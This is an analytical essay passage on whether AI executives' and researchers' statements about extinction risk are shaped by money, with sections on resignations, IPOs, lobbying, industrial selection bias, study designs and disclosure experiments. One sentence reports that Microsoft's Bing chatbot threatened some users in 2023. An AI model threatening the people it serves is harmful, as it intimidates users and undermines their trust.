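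Sam Altman's record is more revealing because his emphasis changed. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023, while OpenAI's business was growing quickly, he said that he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct. His 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" named changes in the job market as a downside and didn't mention extinction. Amodei's emphasis shifted less that year, when he published a long essay on how well AI could turn out, partly to counter his reputation for gloom.

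Alarm that fades as a company grows is the opposite of what the sales theory seems to predict. A defender could reply that a start-up needs attention, while an established company needs calm customers and friendly legislators. That would also explain why Microsoft and Amazon don't issue warnings. But then the warnings should have kept fading, and instead they grew much louder in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were larger than ever. The defender could answer that both companies were about to sell shares and needed attention again. Each reply is reasonable by itself, but together they let the theory explain loud and quiet warnings equally well.

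### People who gave up their shares

People who lose money by leaving an AI company provide a harder test. If their financial stake caused their warnings, the warnings should weaken once they give it up.

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. According to Alexander, the refusal could have cost him $2 million in equity. That May, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back former employees' vested shares, but Kokotajlo had already accepted the risk of losing his. He now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit. In September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

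Christiano was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and probably gave up millions of dollars in equity. In a thread reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt". He resigned about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Someone who saw the warnings as a way to raise the share price would have had a strong reason to delay resigning.

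Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording for the press to sound sensible, though he hears the same people express fear in private. But the sales theory predicts that executives should sound more frightened in public than among colleagues. Coxon is only one witness, and he is alarmed himself, so he may have sought out alarmed colleagues. Internal messages would be better evidence, as they eventually were for the tobacco industry.

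These cases show that some people hold the belief strongly enough to give up money for it. They don't show what the average employee thinks, because people choose whether to leave and whether to explain why. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are very alarmed. In one year, 10 of the alarmed employees resign and say why, while 90 of the others leave for ordinary reasons and say nothing. Every leaver journalists quote is alarmed, although nine out of ten leavers were not. Leavers can also acquire new financial interests. Kokotajlo and Christiano went on to run nonprofits that depend on donors who take the danger seriously, although they probably earn less there than they could have by staying.

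Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and has put the chance of disaster between 10% and 50%. Alexander counts him among experts without a major company behind them, but that was true only after Hinton resigned. Hinton fits better with the people who left AI companies. He spoke far more freely after leaving, which suggests that a job at a large AI company can discourage people from voicing warnings.

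### What companies tell investors and lawmakers

If warnings about AI's dangers help a company raise money, it should emphasise them most when it is selling shares. Anthropic's prospectus has 94 pages of risks, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*, but very little of that space covers the danger of extinction. Mowshowitz adds that the company understated its willingness to accept real costs for safety. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports that in the video Anthropic showed to investors, Amodei spoke of "an age of miracles" and said the company had to manage the risks carefully. Weeks earlier, he had published an appeal for the industry to slow down together.

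The prospectus doesn't contradict that appeal. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic would slow down alongside its competitors but not alone. He also finds that the company's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if this fails. Anthropic had warned the public about this same process in June. A company can sincerely fear a race and still take part in it, and Anthropic's investors have now funded its participation.

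The quieter tone is only moderate evidence against a simple sales theory. A prospectus is a legal document, and newspapers had covered the warnings for months, so Anthropic had no need to repeat them. Advertising is a cleaner test, because companies choose what to put in it. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, which had themes such as empowerment and efficiency and showed AI organising a book club or helping a child write a fan letter. His own evidence suggests that when companies pay to reach customers, they present AI as helpful and harmless.

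Whether the regulatory-capture theory holds depends on which rules the companies support. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. That threshold spared small companies, so a developer that wanted to burden smaller rivals had little to gain from the bill. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

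OpenAI's opposition fits the theory that companies resist rules that would cost them money. Anthropic's lukewarm support is evidence against capture, since the bill would have applied to Anthropic but not to most start-ups. A sceptic could say that Anthropic already did much of what the bill required, so the new costs would have fallen mainly on large competitors. To test that, a researcher would have to estimate each company's compliance costs for many bills before looking at its positions.

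*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a wider study, also found more resistance to regulation than support for it. It examined 100 articles published around the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and identified 249 cases that matched known patterns of corporate influence. Attempts to control the public story were among the most common, and the dominant message was that regulation stifles innovation. If large companies were mainly using fear to obtain rules, one would expect fear to be the dominant message. But the researchers were looking for corporate influence and had no comparison group. They also counted cases without measuring their effect, and a few private meetings about extinction could affect policy more than many complaints about red tape.

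OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is an example of how far a company's warnings and its leaders' political spending can diverge. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that he is one of the main backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that regards most AI safety regulation as an obstacle to innovation. Brockman may have had similar priorities as early as 2017. Alexander quotes the New Yorker's account of a meeting that year at which an OpenAI adviser, Page Hedley, proposed a coalition of AI developers to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Hedley had taken a side in the dispute he was recalling, but Brockman's later donations are consistent with his account.

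### Whether investors pay for warnings

Warnings can only work as a sales pitch to investors if investors like them. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) reports what several financial professionals said in the week that Coxon resigned. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said that investors don't ask whether a company might end civilisation. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the warnings might even help, because governments and companies would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. He said that a company wants this kind of attention before a share sale.

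Others were less sure. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some of his colleagues feared the talk could backfire by tempting the White House to take a share of the company. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty update that wiped out much of the market value of the security firm CrowdStrike. Singh supports Serazio's theory and Kedrosky describes a way it could fail, but a handful of opinions can't establish how warnings affect a price.

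Anthropic's expected valuation gives a rough check. In August, investors expected about $2 trillion. By late October, after the September warnings, they expected $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). If the warnings were meant to raise the valuation, they didn't prevent a fall of 12.5% to 25%. They may not have caused the fall either, since share prices in general had weakened by the time Anthropic listed.

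Demand recovered in November. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the planned range. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares that staff and others have the right to claim later. On 19 November, their first day of trading, the shares closed at just over $97 while US share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. First-day jumps are common because banks tend to set the offer price low, so the 17% rise doesn't measure investors' views on extinction risk. OpenAI filed confidential papers for its own share sale in June, but by late October observers expected the sale in 2027, Parekh reported.

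Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, researchers can run an event study, a standard method in finance. They compare the share's movement after each warning with the movement they would have expected from the market that day:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If Anthropic's share price rises 3% after a warning on a day when it would normally have risen 1%, the abnormal return is 2%. If the price moves by about 4% on a typical day for unrelated reasons, a researcher would need around 60 separate warnings to expect to distinguish an average effect of 1% from chance. The study would also have to leave out warnings that coincide with other news. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in the same fortnight as their warnings, and a new model can move a share price by itself.

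Nvidia's share price could help separate two explanations. If investors take a warning as proof that AI is powerful, they should expect more demand for chips and bid up Nvidia's shares too. If they take it as a sign of coming regulation, the shares should fall.

### The same tests for people who dismiss the danger

Jensen Huang has run Nvidia since 1993, so there is no record of what he thought about AI when he had no stake in selling chips. In 2023 he told the New Yorker that AI only processes data, compared it with a microwave oven, and said he had never worried about it. His estimate of a zero chance that the world will end by 2030 therefore reflects a view he held before rivals' warnings began to threaten sales. The tobacco theory could still be right about him, since Nvidia already stood to gain from AI in 2023.

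His estimate of zero is less extreme than it sounds beside the surveys, because the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey has no deadline. Many of the researchers who gave that figure would presumably have given a much lower one for 2030. But the evidence can't support his certainty, since even someone who thinks the danger is very small can't know that it is exactly zero.

Yann LeCun, who now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him for their work on neural networks, don't run AI companies and are very worried. Alexander mentions this contrast in passing. It fits the tobacco theory, but three people is a very small sample. If one of them was going to be unworried for reasons unrelated to money, there was a one in three chance that he would be the one with the company.

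LeCun also dismissed the danger for years while he worked at Meta, so his new company can't have created the view. The same reasoning clears Amodei of inventing his warnings. But Meta had a stake too, so the fairest match for Amodei's 2013 debate would be something LeCun said before he joined Meta, then called Facebook, at the end of that year. His departure from Meta doesn't work as a test of forfeited equity either, because he exchanged one stake in AI for another.

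There is some evidence of Zuckerberg's motive. The journalist Cade Metz reported that Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI, so in 2014 he invited Elon Musk to a meeting, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings. This supports the tobacco theory better than any public statement does, because it connects the dismissal to fear of regulation. But tobacco companies were dishonest because they knew more than they admitted, and the report doesn't show that Zuckerberg privately believed the danger was real. He would also have had good reason to keep the warnings from lawmakers if he thought they were false.

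Casper and colleagues describe a case in which researchers can count undisclosed company ties. In 2024, seventeen authors published an article that called for AI policy based on science and evidence, and for a high standard of evidence before governments commit to strong measures. Five of them had company ties that the article didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded companies such as Databricks and World Labs. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't name them.

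The missing disclosure is a fault, because a legislator who saw only university names would not have known that some authors had company ties. But without a comparison, the share with ties, five out of seventeen (29%), is weak evidence that money produced the argument. Prominent AI researchers often have company ties, and an equally prominent group that wanted immediate rules might have just as many. Casper and colleagues identified no such tie for the other twelve authors, who signed the same text.

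People outside the industry have also argued for waiting. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of disaster from AGI aren't meaningful, because there are no past cases to learn from. They sell a book critical of AI, which gives them a financial interest in dismissing its capabilities but no obvious reason to protect developers from regulation. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has the opposite financial interest but reaches a similar conclusion. He wants lawmakers to wait until they understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as part of one camp.

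One way to tell caution from self-interest is to check whether a speaker holds claims about AI's benefits to the same standard as claims about its harms. Venture investors routinely put money into undemonstrated benefits, so an investor who rejects "hypotheticals" about harm appears to use two standards. Investors could justify the difference by saying that they risk their own clients' money while a law binds everyone, but that defence fails if they also ask the government to support AI because of equally hypothetical benefits. A researcher could code each speaker's statements about benefits and harms and compare people with and without investments in AI, but nobody appears to have done so.

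### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

The tests so far use what people said, so they miss findings a company kept to itself. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, at least two employees had left over this. One was Tom Cunningham, a data scientist who moved to METR. In a parting message to colleagues, he complained that the economic research team was becoming the company's advocacy arm.

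The team's reporting line made the charge more plausible. Its head, the economist Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, who ran OpenAI's public affairs. Shortly before the dispute became public, the team had announced that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

OpenAI rejected the accusation. A spokesperson told WIRED that the team did rigorous work to help the public understand AI's effects on the economy, including possible disruption. Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI shouldn't avoid hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world has to build solutions as well as point out problems. Kwon fairly described what people expect from a company, but his answer is also an admission that OpenAI weighs more than scientific interest when it decides what to publish, which is close to Cunningham's complaint.

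Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, left in 2024, saying that the limits on publishing had become too much for him. He said OpenAI was so prominent, and so many people reviewed its work, that he could hardly publish on all the topics he cared about. Those obstacles might have delayed flattering findings too, so his departure is weaker evidence than it may seem that OpenAI held back unflattering ones in particular.

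If OpenAI did hold back figures on job losses, that would count against the sales theory. Proof that a product can replace employees would be one of the best advertisements for its power, and Amodei, who runs a rival company, has predicted mass unemployment without visible harm to its sales. The tobacco theory would explain the withholding better, because a company that fears angry voters and new laws has a reason to keep such figures private.

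To settle the matter, outsiders would need to compare OpenAI's published papers with a dated list of the projects the team started and the question each was meant to answer. Casper and colleagues describe a more visible gap. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. People knew about the threats because they happened in public, but they would not learn about a company's unpublished study of job losses unless somebody resigned and talked about it.

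## Separating bias from expertise, access and prior belief

An engineer at an AI company may sound more optimistic about AI than a professor because she owns shares in the company. She may also have spent the past month using a model the professor can't use yet, or have taken the job because she already expected AI to transform the world. Any of these would make staff sound more optimistic than professors, so the difference alone is weak evidence that financial interests shape what staff say. Similarly, a safety researcher whose grant depends on people worrying about AI may sound alarmed because of the grant, or because he has run more tests for dangerous behaviour than his critics have.

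The gap in access between insiders and outsiders may be growing. In the interview study mentioned earlier, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) spoke to 25 researchers, 11 of them current or former staff of leading developers. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep more of the best coding and research systems for internal use. If they are right, outsiders will find it even harder to tell whether an optimistic insider is biased or well informed.

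AI researchers who move to companies also differ from those who stay at universities. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) traced the careers of 60,701 AI researchers through their publications and found that 4,751 (8%) had moved from a university to a company. Papers by those who moved averaged 4.2 citations, against 1.3 for those who stayed. In any given year, researchers who published on deep learning, the method behind today's models, were about 76% more likely to move than those who didn't. Among researchers with similar citations, output and networks, the difference was 19%. People who took up deep learning early presumably thought well of it before they joined a company.

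### How money can tilt a field of honest researchers

Industrial selection happens when companies fund researchers whose methods already tend to give answers that suit the companies. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a disastrous example from heart medicine. In the late 1970s, some cardiologists thought drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would also prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by counting deaths, which took years. Two enthusiasts, Morganroth and Winkle, checked only whether the drugs steadied the heartbeat, which took days or weeks.

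Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure. Those researchers published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on panels that advised the regulator, and researchers without industry money adopted the measure too. In 1989, a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the odds of dying. The lowest estimates are that they killed tens of thousands of people.

Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he worked with industry, so a study of his statements would have found no effect of money. Winkle changed his mind when he noticed a potentially deadly side effect. He began stricter tests, and the companies cancelled his contracts.

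Holman and Bruner also simulated 20 researchers choosing between a drug and no treatment, where no treatment was slightly better. The researchers all reasoned correctly from their data, but they measured success in different ways, some of which made the drug look better than it was. A company paid for extra experiments by researchers who used those methods, and newcomers tended to copy the most productive researchers. The more the company spent, the less often the group settled on no treatment. When everyone used the same method, the money had no effect, because the company had no differences in method to select for.

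In that simulation, the company knew in advance whose methods would suit it. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) simulated a company that had to learn this from results, and the company still tilted the group. Both simulations show that the mechanism can work, but their settings are invented, so they can't show how much of the tilt in any real field the mechanism explains.

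Funding can change the balance of published findings without changing any researcher's views. Suppose five researchers use a method that favours a product, five use one that doesn't, and each publishes two papers a year. Half of the 20 papers are favourable. If a company's grants let the first five publish four papers each, 20 of the 30 papers are favourable, or 67%. Readers who count papers will be misled, even though the grants are no evidence of whether any one of the ten researchers is sincere.

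The funded work can even be excellent. According to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), the tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose research convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. His findings were true, and they helped the industry point to causes of cancer other than smoking.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* argues that technology companies can select researchers through access to data as well as through money. Two academics with existing ties to Meta led the outside team in a study of the 2020 US election. They could recruit only researchers who had taken part in an earlier Meta data project, and Meta had to approve every experiment. The project's observer called this "independence by permission". Such access can advance a researcher's career because top journals favor large datasets. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that social media papers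 with company ties had about twice the impact of other papers, though better data may explain some of the difference.

Funders of AI research have similar opportunities in both directions. A developer could fund academics who test models on short, tidy tasks, where models do well, and a donor worried about extinction could fund academics who build scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. Both groups might report their results honestly.

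### Selection and influence among expert witnesses

Psychologists have measured selection and influence separately among experts who testify in court. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would take death penalty cases only for the defence, and none would take them only for the prosecution. On a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, those 18 averaged 2.0, compared with 3.3 for the 140 who would work for any party. Their views on the death penalty therefore helped determine who might pay them.

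*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* paid 108 experts to assess the same offenders, leading some to believe that the defence had hired them and others that the prosecution had. The "prosecution" experts tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap that large, a randomly chosen "prosecution" expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen "defence" expert about 73% of the time, instead of half the time. The experts hadn't chosen their side, so their earlier opinions can't easily explain the gap.

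The effect is not always so clear. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, randomly assigned 159 psychologists and psychology students to a side in a child abuse case. The assigned side did not significantly affect how credible they found the child's statement, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against it than those working for the child's side did.

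Researchers could run the same experiment on AI by paying 200 reviewers to assess one model's test results. They would tell a random half that the developer had commissioned the review, and the rest that an insurer had. Random assignment would remove systematic differences in knowledge and prior belief between the two groups, but the experiment would not show how a reviewer who owns $5 million in shares behaves, since these reviewers would receive only a small fee.

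### Before and after a stake begins

Researchers can't randomly give people $5 million in shares, so they have to follow people whose stakes change. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (VanderWeele, Mathur and Chen, 2018) uses marriage to explain why people need to be followed over time. Married people are happier on average, but happy people are also more likely to marry. A single survey can't separate these two effects, so researchers need to know how happy people were before they married.

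For AI, a researcher could collect statements from people who later joined an AI company, and match each person with someone in the same field who had made similar statements but didn't join. Suppose strongly optimistic statements become more common in both groups:

joined: 45% − 30% = 15 points

did not join: 38% − 30% = 8 points

difference: 15 − 8 = 7 points

This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences in temperament, because each person serves as their own baseline, and of public progress in AI, which both groups saw. But if the people who joined were already becoming optimistic faster, the gap in optimism would have widened even without the job. To check for this, the researcher needs at least two measurements from before the move.

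Inside knowledge could also account for all 7 points. Without the job, about 38% of the people who joined would have been strongly optimistic. If one in nine of the other 62% became strongly optimistic after seeing unreleased models, the share would rise to 45% without any financial influence. Statistical adjustment can't separate the effect of inside knowledge from that of money when nearly everyone who joined has seen such models and nearly everyone else hasn't.

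Researchers can separate the effect of inside knowledge from the effect of financial interest in several ways. They can count only claims about models that the public could already use. They can also compare the claims of company staff and outsiders again after the company releases a model. If the staff differed only because they had seen the evidence early, the outsiders' claims should move closer to theirs. Another comparison group is outside testers who see models before release but own no shares in the company.

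People who leave a company keep most of their inside knowledge for a while, so a sudden change in what they say is hard to attribute to a change in access. But many keep their shares, so they still have a financial stake. Their reasons for leaving may also explain what they say next, as with the people who resigned in protest.

### Events that the speaker did not choose

A stronger design uses a change in financial stake that is unrelated to the speaker's current opinions. *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) uses the dates when chief executives' shares "vest". Executives often receive shares that they can't sell until these scheduled dates. Boards had set the dates about three years earlier on average, so they could hardly have known which months would bring good news.

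Chief executives released about 20% more news whose timing they control, such as product announcements, in months when vesting equity made them likely to sell shares. The increase came from positive news. News with a fixed timetable, such as earnings reports, did not increase. The executives also released less news in the months just before and after, which suggests that they moved announcements to suit their sales. The effect disappeared when the only equity vesting was options that were worthless at the current share price.

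This is unusually good evidence that money affects what executives announce and when, but it doesn't show that the announcements were false. The gain was also small, about $21,000 a year for an average executive with $5.3 million in vesting shares and options.

Researchers could apply this design to publicly traded AI companies. After a company lists, staff usually face a lock-up, a period in which they can't sell some or all of their shares. When it expires, they know and believe much the same as they did the week before, but a high share price matters more to them. Researchers would compare staff statements in the weeks around that date with statements by staff at companies with no lock-up expiring then. Some lock-ups end after an earnings report or once the share price reaches a set level, and those dates are less useful because they coincide with news. The design also can't detect someone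 who exaggerates by the same amount all year.

Other events need more care. A lost grant is informative if the donor went bankrupt, but Winkle lost his contracts because of what he had found, so he changed his mind before he lost the money. When a large developer buys a start-up, the start-up's ordinary employees acquire a stake in the buyer without having applied to work there, but they may also get access to its unreleased models on the same day.

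### Larger stakes and topics without a stake

If money shifts claims, larger stakes should usually shift them more. But the people with the most shares also tend to be senior, have the most access to inside information and have believed in the company longest. Comparing people of the same rank who joined shortly before and shortly after a jump in the share price helps separate these factors. Suppose two engineers each received $300,000 in shares, one at $10 a share and the other three months later at $30. At a price of $90, the first has $2.7 million and the second $900,000, although their jobs and knowledge are similar. The earlier recruit may still have believed in the company slightly more. Finding no difference between earlier and later recruits' claims wouldn't rule out bias either, because $900,000 may already be enough to have the full effect.

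Control topics test whether the groups differ even where no money is at stake. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for such a "negative control". Here, the financial stake must not affect what people say about the control topic, and the other suspected causes of a difference between the groups must affect what people say about the control topic and the main topic alike.

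A researcher could ask AI company staff and professors about progress in gene therapy as well as AI. If staff are 15 points more optimistic than professors about AI and 10 points more optimistic about gene therapy, general enthusiasm for technology may explain 10 of the 15 points. The other 5 could still come from inside knowledge of unreleased models, which the gene therapy question doesn't control for. For people who warn about AI, the control could be another danger, such as earthquakes. Pandemics would be a poor choice if the donor who funds their AI work also funds work on pandemics.

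Bots and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand what will count as no difference on the control topic. Even then, a result of zero isn't conclusive. *Negative controls* points out that two biases in opposite directions can cancel, and that a difference on the control topic may come from a problem the researcher didn't have in mind, such as faulty measurement.

### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

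Many studies can't use any of these designs and report only a risk ratio. The E-value measures how strong a hidden difference between the groups would have to be to produce that ratio without any effect of money. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula for a risk ratio (RR) above 1:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The review of guidelines, editorials and other medical advice found a combined ratio of 1.26:

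1.26 + √(1.26 × 0.26) ≈ 1.83

To explain that result completely, another characteristic would have to be at least 1.83 times as common among authors with a conflict and make favourable recommendations at least 1.83 times as likely. If one link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. This threshold, called the E-value, is only 1.40 at the lower end of the confidence interval, 1.09.

An E-value of 1.83 would be much less reassuring in a study of AI. The formula comes from a limit derived in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015). If a characteristic is *a* times as common among people with a stake and makes favourable claims *b* times as likely, the largest risk ratio it can create is

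(*a* × *b*) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

Suppose company staff are 50 times as likely as outsiders to have used an unreleased model. Then *a* is 50, and a modest effect of inside knowledge, with *b* only about 1.27, would be enough to produce a ratio of 1.26.

Even a very large E-value can't rule out selection. The odds ratio for the reviews of passive smoking was 88. Taking its square root, as the tutorial recommends for common outcomes, gives an approximate risk ratio of 9.4 and an E-value of about 18. Hardly any ordinary difference between authors is strong enough to explain that association, but prior opinion could be if tobacco companies hired people who already thought passive smoking was harmless.

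### How many statements and speakers a study needs

A study that is too small will probably miss a real effect. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. To distinguish 60% favourable statements from 40%, the number of independent statements needed in each group is

*n* = 7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.2² ≈ 94.

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the usual 5% significance threshold with 80% power.

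Statements by one person are not independent. If each speaker contributes five, and any two statements by the same speaker have a correlation of 0.5, the requirement grows by a factor of

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3.

Each group then needs about 282 statements, or 57 speakers. Each additional statement from the same speaker helps less, and each group needs at least 47 speakers no matter how many statements the researcher collects. Colleagues also repeat each other. If the average positions of people at one company have a correlation of just 0.1, then 19 of them provide about as much information as seven unconnected people.

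Smaller effects take larger studies to detect. If the true shares were 63% and 50%, a ratio of 1.26, each group would need about 135 speakers with five statements each. If the researcher missed some speakers' financial stakes, each group would need more speakers.

Repeated statements help more in a before-and-after study, because a person's stable views cancel out. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between any two statements by the same person, detecting the 7-point difference in the earlier example would take about 725 people in each group with one statement per person before and one after, but only about 150 with five before and five after.

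### A protocol for a feasible study

This protocol tests whether joining an AI developer makes researchers' capability claims more favourable. Thousands of researchers have done so, so it should be possible to find 150 with enough public statements.

1. **Register the plan.** Publish the sources, coding rules, main comparison and thresholds before collecting any statements.
2. **Choose the people.** Find 150 researchers who joined a leading developer in the same two years. Match each with someone who didn't join but had the same field, seniority, citation record and earlier views. People who turned down an offer are ideal matches.
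3. **Record the stakes.** Fill in a coding sheet for everyone, and search a random part of the comparison group a second time for hidden stakes.
4. **Collect the statements.** Take five per person from one to two years before the move and five from six to 18 months after it. Use talks, interviews and personal posts, and leave out company announcements. Skip the last year before the move, when the person may have been hoping for a job.
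5. **Hide the speakers.** Remove names, employers and dates of joining, then have two people code each statement separately.
6. **Make the main comparison.** Count only claims about models that were public at the time, and subtract the change among the matched people from the change among those who joined.
7. **Run the checks.** Repeat the comparison for unreleased models, before and after their release. Compare statements around lock-up expiries, and send everyone a short survey with a control topic. Many won't answer. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to get their 25 interviews.

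The same steps would work for risk statements by people who join safety nonprofits, or for capability claims by academics who sign contracts to write books against AI.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| People who joined were more optimistic years earlier, and the gap didn't grow | Selection |
| The gap grows only for unreleased models and closes after their release | Inside knowledge |
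| The gap grows equally on the control topic | A general change in outlook |
| The gap grows for public models, and again as a lock-up expires | Influence of money |
| The gap grows for public models but doesn't move around lock-up expiries | Money, loyalty to colleagues or company rules on what staff may say |

With 150 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 5 points on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 2 points or less would put the whole interval below about 7, so the registered plan should state that such an estimate counts against a bias of 7 points or more.

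## What disclosure changes and what it does not

Disclosure is usually the first remedy people propose for a conflict of interest, and often the only one, because it is easy to ask speakers to declare their stakes. It could prompt the audience to discount a claim. It could also lead speakers to exaggerate less, or to give up the stake, because others can see it. And it could give researchers the data on stakes that they now have to piece together from CVs and tax returns. Disclosure can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others, and experiments on the first two have had some discouraging results.

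### Advisers who disclose

Cain's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* describes the best-known experiment, which Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published in 2005. They asked 147 students to play one of two roles. "Estimators" saw six jars of coins from three feet away for about ten seconds each, and earned more for accurate guesses of their value. "Advisers" examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to an estimator.

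Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and half of this second group had their pay arrangement disclosed to the estimator in a note in large bold type beneath the suggestion. The jars' true average value was $18.16.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
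|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4.00. Estimators became more suspicious, and the gap between the average suggestion and the average guess grew by about $2.67, but that was too little to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain suggests that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice, or because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

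The students tended to undervalue the coins, which complicates the result. Inflated advice pushed guesses towards the truth, and the average guess under disclosure was only two cents off. Estimators' errors still grew, because their individual guesses were more scattered.

A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided this problem by using real houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Each adviser kept the same partner for four rounds and wrote out the disclosure by hand. Suggestions averaged about $204,000 from advisers without a conflict, $236,000 from those with an undisclosed conflict and $255,000 from those who disclosed one. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when advisers disclosed. A direct replication also found that disclosure made the advice more biased.

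Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure made advice less biased where people expected advisers to put clients first, and more biased where they expected self-interest. By this reasoning, a disclosure rule might restrain a safety tester whose profession values accuracy but do little to restrain a salesman.

The advisers in the coin and house experiments also could not give up their conflicts of interest. *Nothing to declare* (Medical Xpress, 2014) describes experiments by Sah and Loewenstein in which a disclosure requirement encouraged people to avoid conflicts when they could. This finding applies to a journalist who writes about AI, because she can sell her AI shares, but much less to a founder whose wealth is mostly in one company.

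Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of the more encouraging experiments, arguing that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Most people with a stake in AI probably believe what they say, which makes their bias harder for listeners to estimate.

### Following advice you don't trust

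A listener can distrust advice and still follow it. For *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired each "chooser" with an adviser. The chooser picked one of two dice lotteries after seeing the prizes for both. In a pilot test, 98% of people preferred lottery A, but advisers with a conflict of interest won a prize only if their chooser picked B.

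When an adviser with a conflict of interest recommended option B, 53% of participants chose it if the adviser didn't mention the conflict, and 81% chose it if the adviser disclosed it. Participants who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less, but they also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable about refusing.

Later experiments varied the prizes, how choosers learned of the conflict, and how they made their decision. The table shows how many followed the bad advice.

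| Setting | With disclosure | Without disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser discloses and watches the choice | 81% | 53% |
| The same, with larger prizes | 82% | 36% |
| Adviser discloses and watches, then the chooser can reconsider alone | 88%, then 50% | 28%, then 28% |
| Adviser discloses, but the chooser decides alone | 59% | 15% |
| Researchers disclose, and the adviser knows | 72% | Not tested |
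| Researchers disclose, and the adviser doesn't know | 47% | Not tested |

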